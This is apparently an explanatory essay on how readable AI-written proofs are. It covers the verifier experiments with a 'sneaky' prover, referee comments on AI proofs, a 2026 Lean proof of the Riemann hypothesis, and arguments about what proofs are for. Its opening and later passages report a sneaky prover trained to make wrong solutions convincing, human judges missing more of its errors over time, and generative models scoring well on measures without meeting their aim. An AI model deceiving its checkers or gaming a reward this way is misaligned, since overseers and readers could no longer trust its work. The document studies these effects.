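In the sneaky role, the first two cases swap. A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average gets −1, which is worse than the −0.5 for a wrong solution with $v=0.5$. The researchers also tried a stricter reward that always ranked correct answers above wrong ones, but it worked less well. They suspect that with this reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning what makes a solution correct.

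Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people became faster and more accurate at judging its work. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and much more often correct. But it was less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A later paper puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

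The method also depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier a tenth the size of the one in the main experiment, training was unstable, and the prover performed poorly and wrote answers that were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its answers were hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

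### Separating the solver from the writer

The experiment probably makes the legibility tax look larger than it needs to be, because people judged the same text in which the model worked out its answer. Training for legibility therefore constrained the model's reasoning as well as its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested using one model to find the answer and another to write it up.

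Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness alone, froze it, and then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator earned reward only if it kept the solver's answer. They used much weaker models than OpenAI had, with Llama-2-7b as both solver and translator, and tested them on 1,024 grade-school problems.

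| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained for correctness alone | 57.0% |
| Trained for correctness and legibility together | 22.3% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |

The third row reproduces the legibility tax, with a larger loss of accuracy than in the original experiment. The fourth row suggests that the tax comes mostly from making the same text work out the answer and explain it clearly. Kim and Lee mention another possible cause, that the model in the third row had no room to reason before writing its solution. Both explanations imply that a model with separate space for its working should lose less accuracy when it has to write clearly.

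Kim and Lee report that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether human readers could check them more easily. Such a test would be useful because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, including when it was wrong, so about 43% of its solutions argued for a wrong answer. A tidy wrong solution could be easier or harder to catch than a messy one.

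The 2026 work confirmed that making solutions more legible can make them less accurate, and it found a way to avoid most of that loss. It did not retest the claim that training for correctness makes solutions harder for people to judge. That claim still rests on Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, which used one set of easy problems and one family of models that are now old. Many newer models also write their reasoning separately from the answer they present, so a user may never have to read the part that training made unreadable.

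Mathematicians already divide the work in a similar way. *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) rewrites a proof by GPT-6 Astra to make it easier to understand. For Erdős problem 728, Aristotle wrote its proof in Lean. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, and the paper's author then worked with ChatGPT to extract a version that people could read. Chuma and colleagues quote Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, as writing that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem."

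### What referees said about AI-written proofs

Research mathematics is a harder test of legibility than word problems, and its readers are experts who have more than 45 seconds to read an answer. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never been public. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from May and June 2026 with ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages.

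They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by academic teams, that call such models repeatedly. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then met to referee the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written which. They gave the most weight to correctness but also commented on novelty, exposition and citations.

The editors passed 17 of the 39 submitted solutions, rating them essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. But a pass is little evidence of good writing, because the organisers told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations.

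Several passing solutions were poorly written. The editors rated the UCLA team's solution to problem 6 as essentially flawless, but one referee found its arguments so "interleaved and unmotivated" that it was hard to check line by line. Another said that ChatGPT's solution to the same problem followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". One correct solution to problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and the referees agreed that the solution would not meet publication standards. In a solution to problem 1, the technical details were all correct, but a summary of the strategy midway through was misleading or false.

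A recurring complaint was that the solutions tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes citing only "standard arguments". One solution spelled out that $(d-1)-b=d-b-1$. None of the solutions to problems 2 and 7 included a figure, although mathematicians in those areas would expect one.

Some of the writing was good. Referees thought that, apart from its citations, ChatGPT's solution to problem 1 was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one. One referee called a solution to problem 7 the closest to what "an actual mathematician" might write. ChatGPT's attempt at problem 8 was generally clear, but it left out the most important step, and the editors rejected it.

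These comments show that a correct AI proof can be unpleasant to read, but they don't show that training for correctness is the cause. Nobody compared similar models with and without such training. ChatGPT's prompt may also have contributed. ChatGPT was asked for a complete and rigorous proof, with a proof or citation for every intermediate statement, but not for an explanation of the main idea. That could easily produce too much routine detail, but it can't explain why the hard steps had too little. Training with a proof assistant can't explain that either, because a proof assistant would reject a gap. A reward for final answers could explain it, because a model can reach the right answer without justifying the hardest step.

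The pattern continued with newer models. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) published results from a third batch of problems, in which referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its responses had negative average scores for exposition. The quality of its writing varied widely between problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, notes that four of ProofCouncil's submissions got full marks for exposition.

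### When the machine's proof is easier to follow

Extra detail can also help a reader. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had copies of GPT-5 write and criticise proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, then compared the five resulting proofs with published human ones. The lengths below are in words and symbols separated by spaces.

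| Problem | Human proof | Machine proof | Le Duc and Liberti's impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 | 1,105 | The machine missed a shortcut |
| 2 | 495 | 490 | The human proof is geometrically clearer |
| 3 | 320 | 604 | The human proof leaves more for the reader to work out |
| 4 | 599 | 690 | The proofs are almost the same |
| 5 | 434 | 434 | The human proof looks neater, but the machine gives more detail and its inferences are easier to understand |

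The length of these proofs is a poor guide to how easy they are to read. The machine's proof of problem 3 is nearly twice as long as the human one because it fills in steps, while its proof of problem 1 is more than three times as long because it uses a worse approach. On problem 5, where Le Duc and Liberti found the machine's inferences easier to understand, the two proofs are exactly the same length. The difference on problem 2 arose partly because the model was prompted to use algebra for geometry problems.

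These are two authors' impressions of five proofs, so they can't establish which kind of proof is generally easier to read. They do show why "shorter" would be a bad definition of "more legible", since a student may need steps that an expert would rather skip.

### Whether a proof can be too smooth

If developers did find a good way to reward clear writing, a model might over-optimise for it. Tao (2026) warns of this in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, though he expects AI's mathematical writing to improve considerably. He makes much the same complaint as the First Proof referees, that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivialities and passes quickly over the most interesting parts. His observation may not be independent of theirs, since he helped lead the team behind one of the four systems and cites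 the trial.

Tao reasons that human authors leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. He calls these "natural friction" and distinguishes them from artificial friction, such as typos and clumsy phrasing. Natural friction helps readers see where to slow down, and Tao thinks it is one of the main ways people in a field pass on tacit knowledge. A model that polishes a proof may remove both kinds, which makes the text "easy to read and hard to learn from" because the hard steps then look as easy as the routine ones.

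The essay supports this with Tao's own experience. It reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered in annotations that Tao made as a frustrated young reader. By struggling through such papers, Tao came to understand how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought them out. But he doesn't say how much he would have learned from clearer versions. Tao, one of the most successful mathematicians alive, is also not a typical reader, and others may have struggled with Bourgain's papers and given up.

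Some evidence supports a related worry, that smooth writing can hide mistakes. ChatGPT's attempt at problem 8 was lucid but flawed. In its attempt at problem 5, it called one claim the "key point" and then justified it by misquoting a known result, an error that referees said a non-expert would struggle to locate. In a pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues, people also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but there were only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order and may have become tired. The polished text in all of these cases was wrong or incomplete, whereas Tao's claim is about what readers learn from correct proofs.

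His argument is therefore a conjecture, though a plausible and testable one. Researchers could give students the same correct proof in two versions, one evenly polished and one with the author's hesitations and warnings left in, then ask them to adapt the argument to a new problem. A third version could be polished but include a note on which step is hard and why. If students learned as much from that version as from the one with the hesitations, models could keep the polish and add the note.

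## Verified proofs of 2026 that few people can follow

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, without the kind of prose that First Proof's referees had been able to criticize. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the note describes the mathematics only in fragments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. He had also drafted a prose version with Claude but was holding it back because it ran past 250,000 pages.

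Three days later Alpöge admitted on X that the page count was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would still take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge added that he would bet most of the argument was unnecessary.

### The checks on the Riemann proof

The code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. Its main file proves the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

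The certificate that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the next day covers the Riemann hypothesis itself, whose formal statement was already in Mathlib. The generalized statements were in Alpöge's own files, so somebody had to separately compare them with the textbook versions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, did this and ran his own checks on all five theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof passed the same kinds of check that Sutherland had run, including one in which an independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the five results depend on.

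Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude had also produced the proof, but the verdicts came from the kernels, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks.

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. The communities ended their statement by saying they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Two days later, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

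*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes another proof that appeared on the same day, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted the 940-page draft, which another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in the argument. Mathematicians could follow Masullo's reasoning but couldn't yet rely on it, whereas they could rely on Alpöge's theorem within a day because the check didn't require anyone to follow the reasoning.

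### How much of the length was necessary

Volunteers tried to shorten Alpöge's code by deleting whatever the five theorems did not use. According to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), automatic tools could remove at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. That made most of the length look necessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a rewrite he had produced with colleagues and Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, about 0.5% of the original length.

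Rewriting can shorten code that deletion can't, because code can be wasteful even when all of it is used. Suppose a file proves that 2 + 3 = 3 + 2, 2 + 4 = 4 + 2 and so on for a thousand pairs of numbers, and uses each fact once. A tool that looks for unused facts will find none, but a rewrite could replace them all with one proof that $a+b=b+a$.

The final argument probably contained waste too, not just the groundwork. Jay reports that this argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code, while the rest builds tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. But 6.6% is still around a million lines, more than ten times the length of the whole rewrite.

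More than 99% of the original lines were therefore unnecessary for proving these theorems, and a still shorter proof may exist. Lean accepted both versions, since it checks validity and not length. The original is weak evidence about how training affects proofs, though, because there was little time to edit it. Alpöge's timeline ends on November 16, four days before the release. Once people at Anthropic wanted a short version, Claude helped them produce one within days.

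Jay says that compiling the original proof took 21 hours on a powerful rented server, while an ordinary 12-core machine can compile the rewritten version in an hour or two. Rubinstein finished checking the rewritten version on November 26, and all six kernels he used accepted it.

It's less clear how much easier the proof became to read. Sernau's team posted two editions. The shorter one, which aims for the fewest possible lines, has 76,000. The edition meant for readers adds explanations and a guide to the files, and is four times as long, at about 300,000 lines of code.

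Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on scaling down the 250,000-page figure that turned out to be a joke. Starting from 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Both estimates are very rough, because a line of compressed code may need much more explanation than a line of the original.

### What readers pieced together in the first days

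*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), published on the day of the release, lists three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". Digestion is the human work of simplifying a proof, explaining it and connecting it to known theory.

The highest on the scale was a proof by Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up in finite time. Tao called it human-readable. Next was Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without the external force in OpenAI's earlier result. Tao thought its strategy was broadly clear: find an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies close to it. But the paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last because it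 existed only in Lean. All three results have Lean proofs, so whether a result has one doesn't indicate where it falls on this scale.

Readers did learn something about the Riemann proof quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide from a group reading the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the hypothesis. The estimate concerns sums such as

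$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)\,y,$$

where $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The subtracted terms remove the growth that one would expect from the average spacing of the primes, so $G$ measures how unevenly the primes are distributed.

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, $G(y)$ grows no faster than $\sqrt y$. If the zeta function instead had a zero with real part 0.6, the sum would swing up and down by amounts that grow like $y^{0.6}$. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the proof bounds suitable combinations of such sums from above, with an exponent as close to ½ as one likes. The bound holds throughout ranges from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large $Y$. A zero with real part 0.6 would eventually break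 the bound with exponent 0.59, for example. The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the line, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out those to the left.

The hard part is proving the bound. Maier traces the approach to Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, where the task is to count points. The method constructs a nonzero polynomial that vanishes many times at each point. A nonzero polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ roots, counting repetitions, so if it vanishes $m$ times at each point, there are at most $D/m$ points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating it through a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the range of primes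 in the sum, so for primes up to a million the chain has on the order of a thousand.

Rubinstein's own guide, a working draft written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality in the style of classical number theory, but it only reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. So in the first days, a reader could learn why the inequality would imply the Riemann hypothesis but not why the inequality was true.

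Better writing will help with only part of this, because few readers know all the mathematics the proof uses. In a Quanta Magazine report that Torres cites, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Tao expected mathematicians to take some time to digest the proof, but noted that they could at least ask a human author for help. That is an advantage, although the author himself still has much of the proof to learn.

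### Results that people could take apart

Other AI results of 2026 were much easier to understand. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Finer grids do better, because points can be one unit apart in more directions. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, a step of three across and four up, or four across and three up, also has length one. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the best grids, and in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this.

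Five mathematicians then turned the model's argument into a short, human-checked version. It gives readers a reason to believe the result and shows them how to beat the grids, and they may be able to adapt the method to another distance problem. A proof assistant could have certified the result without anyone writing a version people could learn from.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found in July, needed even less checking. The conjecture was that every polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is a nonzero constant. For example, the map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x+y^2,\,y)$ has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends $(u,v)$ to $(u-v^2,\,v)$. A counterexample has a nonzero constant determinant but sends two different points to the same place. Anyone who has the map and the two points can compute the determinant, substitute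 the points and see that no inverse exists.

That calculation settles the conjecture but doesn't show how anyone could have thought of the map. Tao's digestion, described earlier, supplied most of the missing explanation. A result can be very easy to verify and still need digestion. This one was easier to digest because there was only one short object to explain.

OpenAI's October release was harder to digest because of its size. Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, reports 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge, by contrast, had guided Claude for months. A result from a single prompt may have no human author who can say which ideas mattered or what the model tried first, so readers lose the help that Tao hoped for with the Riemann proof.

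The checking was also less complete. Some of OpenAI's Lean code does not state the main theorem of its paper. If the results with Lean code are all among the 377, the code stated the main theorem for about two thirds of the release. Torres adds that, in mid-November, nobody had yet tested many of the results for altered definitions and kernel bugs. Unlike the Riemann proof, the release included papers in ordinary mathematical prose, but Landymore describes OpenAI's proofs as similarly incomprehensible. He also complains that AI companies publish such work without thorough editing and leave outside mathematicians to sort it out. If every result took five people to digest, as the unit distance disproof did, the release would need nearly 1,900 mathematicians, or fewer if some worked on several results.

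### Theorems that needed only the truth value

A proof can be useful for some purposes even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians have long proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and Maier puts the number of such published results in the thousands. Once the hypothesis is proved, the conclusions of those theorems follow.

A computer can even make the connection itself. The inequality

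$$\sigma(n)<e^{\gamma}\,n\ln\ln n,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of $n$, holds for every $n$ above 5,040 if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. At 5,040 it narrowly fails, since the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right side is about 19,237. Someone had already formalised the link between this inequality, known as Robin's inequality, and the hypothesis. Maier reports that volunteers combined that work with Alpöge's proof and that the result passed a full check. They did not have to understand Alpöge's argument to do this.

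The generalized hypothesis has a more practical use in testing whether a large number is prime. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test that works as follows. Given an odd number $n$, write $n-1=2^s d$ with $d$ odd, and choose a base $a$ between 2 and $n-1$. Compute the remainder when $n$ divides $a^d$, then keep squaring. The number $n$ passes for this base if $a^d$ leaves remainder 1, or if one of

$$a^d,\;a^{2d},\;a^{4d},\;\ldots,\;a^{2^{s-1}d}$$

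leaves remainder $n-1$. A prime passes for every base, while a composite number fails for at least one. The question is how many bases one has to try.

The number $n=2047$ is composite, since it equals $23\times89$. Here $n-1=2\times1023$, so $s=1$ and $d=1023$. Dividing $2^{11}=2048$ by 2047 leaves remainder 1, so $2^{1023}=(2^{11})^{93}$ does too, and 2047 passes for base 2. For base 3, $3^{1023}$ leaves remainder 1565, which is neither 1 nor 2046, so 2047 fails.

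Every base that 2047 passes must leave the same remainder as some square when divided by 89. Base 2 does, because $25^2=625=7\times89+2$, but base 3 does not. Every odd composite number has a similar pattern, described by a Dirichlet character $\chi$, which is a repeating function that satisfies $\chi(ab)=\chi(a)\chi(b)$. All the bases that the composite number passes have $\chi(a)=1$, so any base smaller than the number with a different value shows that it is composite.

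The generalized hypothesis guarantees that a small base of this kind exists. With suitable weights, it limits the imbalance in the values of $\chi$ on primes up to $x$ to roughly $\sqrt x\,\ln n$. If $\chi$ equalled 1 on everything up to $x$, the imbalance would be about $x$, so $x$ could be no more than about $\sqrt x\,\ln n$, and therefore no more than about $(\ln n)^2$.

In 1990 Eric Bach made the constant explicit. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, trying the bases up to $2(\ln n)^2$ is enough. That means bases up to 116 for 2047 and about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number, while trial division of the 100-digit number could require trying divisors with up to 50 digits.

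Alpöge proved the statement that Bach assumed. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, states the theorem in plain language. For every Dirichlet character $\chi$, every zero of its L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. So a number that passes Miller's test for all bases up to Bach's limit is now provably prime. The program does the same calculation as before, and the person running it doesn't need to read any of the 17 million lines, or of the 76,000.

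The practical gain is modest. Since 2002, mathematicians have had a fast primality test that needs no unproved hypothesis, although its best known versions are slower than Miller's test on large numbers. People who need large primes usually accept a tiny chance of error and try random bases, or use other methods that produce a proof. The benefit is greater for mathematicians who had proved theorems by assuming the hypothesis and could not prove them without it.

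These users still depend on the exact statement, because "generalized Riemann hypothesis" can refer to several different claims. Maier points out that Alpöge's theorem does not cover the broader families of L-functions that people often include under the name. For instance, Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of a conjecture of Emil Artin assumes a version for other number systems, which Alpöge's theorem does not establish. Artin's conjecture implies that for infinitely many primes $p$, the decimal expansion of $1/p$ repeats only after $p-1$ digits, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does after six. Alpöge expects his method to extend to further cases, but anyone who wants to extend it will have to understand how it works.

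## The dispute over what mathematical proofs are for

By late November 2026, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but none of them could explain the whole proof. They disagree about how much is missing, partly because they disagree about what a proof is for.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses a small theorem to show what a proof can offer besides the truth of its conclusion. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, then so is their product. For example, $5=2^2+1^2$ and $13=3^2+2^2$, and their product is $65=4^2+7^2$. One proof multiplies out both sides of

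$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2)=(ac-bd)^2+(ad+bc)^2$$

and finds that they agree. That settles the matter, but the formula seems to come from nowhere.

Another proof uses complex numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. The norm of $a+bi$ is $a^2+b^2$, which equals $a+bi$ times its mirror image $a-bi$. It follows quickly that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. For example, $2+i$ and $3+2i$ have norms 5 and 13, and their product is $4+7i$, so 65 is $4^2+7^2$. Multiplying $2+i$ by $3-2i$ instead gives $8-i$, which explains why 65 is also $8^2+1^2$. Replacing $i$ with $\sqrt{-2}$ gives the same result for numbers of the form $a^2+2b^2$. A proof assistant would accept either proof, and someone who only needs the theorem has no reason to prefer either.

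### Tao's five versions of the goal

In his August 2026 essay, where he also warns against overly smooth exposition, Tao tries to state what mathematicians want from solving problems. He starts with the simplest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it without giving mathematicians what they want.

The first version fails because wrong solutions are easy to produce. Tao observes that every mathematician with a public email address gets a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. The second version therefore requires people to verify the solutions. AI systems and proof assistants have made verification much easier, but they can also produce a long, correct proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted it. In August, Tao called such a proof of a major result a very real possibility, and Alpöge released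 one three months later.

The third version adds that mathematicians must be able to understand the result from a clear account. But a correct, readable paper can still have no effect on its field, so the fourth version also requires other mathematicians to digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but Tao doesn't think they and their tools can meet this requirement alone, since it depends on other people's judgement.

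An accepted result may remain in a journal in the form its author first found. In the fifth version, mathematicians must also make it part of the standard theory. They state it in its natural generality, look for the right proof and not just the first one, connect it to related results and teach it to students. This can take centuries. Diophantus knew that 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways more than 1,500 years before Gauss studied the complex numbers that explain it. Tao considers this stage the most valuable, and points out that AI systems also depend on it because they learned from theories that people had organised in this way.

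The Riemann proof got through the first two stages in about a day, and readers were working on the third within a week. The last two may take years. But most papers by human authors never reach the fifth stage either, so that stage makes more sense as a goal for a whole field than as a test for each result. Tao's milder test for a single result is that authors shouldn't publish it if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk about it. By that test, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if software has verified it.

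### Why solving and understanding used to go together

Mathematicians rarely had to spell these goals out because, according to Tao, progress on one usually meant progress on the others. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique. Other people then worked on the technique, students learned it, and authors wrote textbooks about it. Solved problems were therefore a usable proxy for progress on the other goals.

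Tao expects that when people optimise heavily for one or two of the goals, progress on those will stop bringing progress on the others, as Goodhart's law predicts. He gives two reasons why AI makes this likely. Generative models are built to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they are unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. AI companies also profit from achievements that are easy to announce and compare. The first reason applies less to proofs checked in Lean, because Lean rejects a proof that only looks valid, but the second applies just as much.

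In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, explains why solving a famous conjecture was good evidence of a new idea. Proving theorems is so hard for people that they usually have to invent new concepts first. The profession gave its jobs and prizes to people who proved theorems, partly because theorems are easy to judge. Bessis offers his own career as an example. He thinks his best work was a pair of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal, but he owes his standing to a classical conjecture he solved with the help of one of those definitions.

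If Bessis is right, a solved problem stops being good evidence of a new idea once a machine can prove theorems without producing a concept that people can use. This can happen even when nobody optimises heavily for solving problems, and it doesn't depend on how many problems the machine solves.

A weaker link doesn't have to mean less understanding, however. Suppose people solve 100 problems in a field each decade, and 60 of the solutions contain an idea others can use. Then a machine solves 400 more, and people extract a usable idea from 40 of those. The share of solutions with a usable idea drops from 60% to 20%, which will badly mislead a hiring committee that counts solved problems. But the field now has 100 new ideas instead of 60. With these numbers, it would end up worse off only if the machine's solutions drove so many people away that they solved over two thirds fewer problems themselves.

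The best evidence that correct proofs might discourage work in a field comes from long before AI could write proofs. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston recalls proving several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because Thurston was cleaning it out, and graduate students stopped entering it. Thurston thought good questions remained. He blamed his papers, which assumed so much background that newcomers struggled to learn from them, and the lack of credit left for others to earn.

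When Thurston later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put most of his effort into explaining how he thought, and he was slow to publish proofs of everything he could prove. That field thrived. This is only his recollection, and the two fields differed in other ways, but it suggests that a large number of hard-to-read theorems can drive mathematicians out of a subject even when a person writes them.

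Bessis reports a similar case involving AI. The company Math Inc produced a formal proof, about 200,000 lines long, of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Volunteers had been working for years to formalise those results. By Bessis's account, the company took the credit for being first, which left no reward for anyone who turned its code into something reusable. But people quickly explained the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Those were short answers to famous questions, and hundreds of more obscure results would probably not get the same attention.

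### What the Fields medallists allege

On September 11, 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, 2026). Within five days, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog about AI and mathematics.

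The medallists describe famous problems as landmarks. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists therefore call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions without proper write-ups or credit to earlier work, and they fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

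The medallists mainly allege that AI companies have different goals from mathematicians, which is a separate complaint from an AI system failing its user. When OpenAI used its models to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, it wanted a solution and got one. The people the medallists want to protect, such as students and others working on the problem, mostly never asked for the output. Economists call this kind of harm to bystanders an externality.

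The medallists come close to the other complaint in one passage, where they describe a mismatch between what the use of AI produces and its "initial purpose". That would fit the case of a mathematician who asks a model for help understanding a question and gets an unreadable proof. The First Proof referees' comments are better evidence of this problem than anything in the declaration.

The distinction matters because a better training reward might produce a more readable proof, but it wouldn't stop a company from rushing out an announcement. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich and author of one of the two responses on Proofs and Prompts, thinks the allegation is true but obvious, since nobody had reason to expect corporations to share mathematicians' purposes. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that the basic issue is the technology, not the companies' behavior. Existing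 systems can produce fairly good results for a few dollars each, so proofs would accumulate faster than understanding even if every company behaved impeccably.

### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

Some critics go further than Tao, who calls such proofs incomplete. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and shareable to justify belief in a theorem. They say proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe that doesn't rest on someone else's word. Mathematicians routinely trust one another in practice, but in principle each can check a proof alone.

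This seems to be a better argument for checkable proofs than for intelligible ones. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the check of the Riemann proof without taking Alpöge's word for it, although they do have to trust the software. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over thousands of pages, and mathematicians routinely use the result, mostly on the word of others. But an unreadable proof clearly doesn't show them why the theorem is true, and De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger argument when they say that proofs should also convey ideas from one person to another.

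DeMillo and Lipton (2026) take the strictest position in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They say that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all" and conveys only a single bit of information, verified or not verified. In their view, it is effectively useless if a graduate student can't get a new idea from it.

A single bit can be very useful, though, as Miller's primality test shows. DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this kind of objection, and reply that mathematicians don't in practice go back and delete the "if" from theorems that assume a conjecture, because the interesting knowledge in those theorems holds either way. That may be true of the ideas, but someone who wants to certify a particular number as prime with Miller's test needs a proof of the conjecture. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal checkers will never verify interesting theorems, and the Riemann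 proof contradicts this.

Understanding can't replace checking, either. Thurston's essay, a reply to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, which experts had believed because of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that those experts had been careful to say that only the details could settle the question, and that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. The experts were right to be cautious, because the proof had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994.

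Jaffe and Quinn also thought Thurston was too exceptional a mathematician to be a good guide to what others need, because most people who use mathematics rely on the written record. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that Jaffe and Quinn had used his work as an example of insufficiently rigorous mathematics, so he was partly defending himself. People who quote him often forget this. It doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason not to treat his essay as the settled view of the profession.

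Calling the Riemann proof incomplete, or refusing to call it a proof, could affect what journals publish and who gets credit, even though it changes none of the facts about the proof itself. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the more awkward question of in what sense mathematicians collectively know something that none of them has read.

### Whether understanding is the goal for everyone

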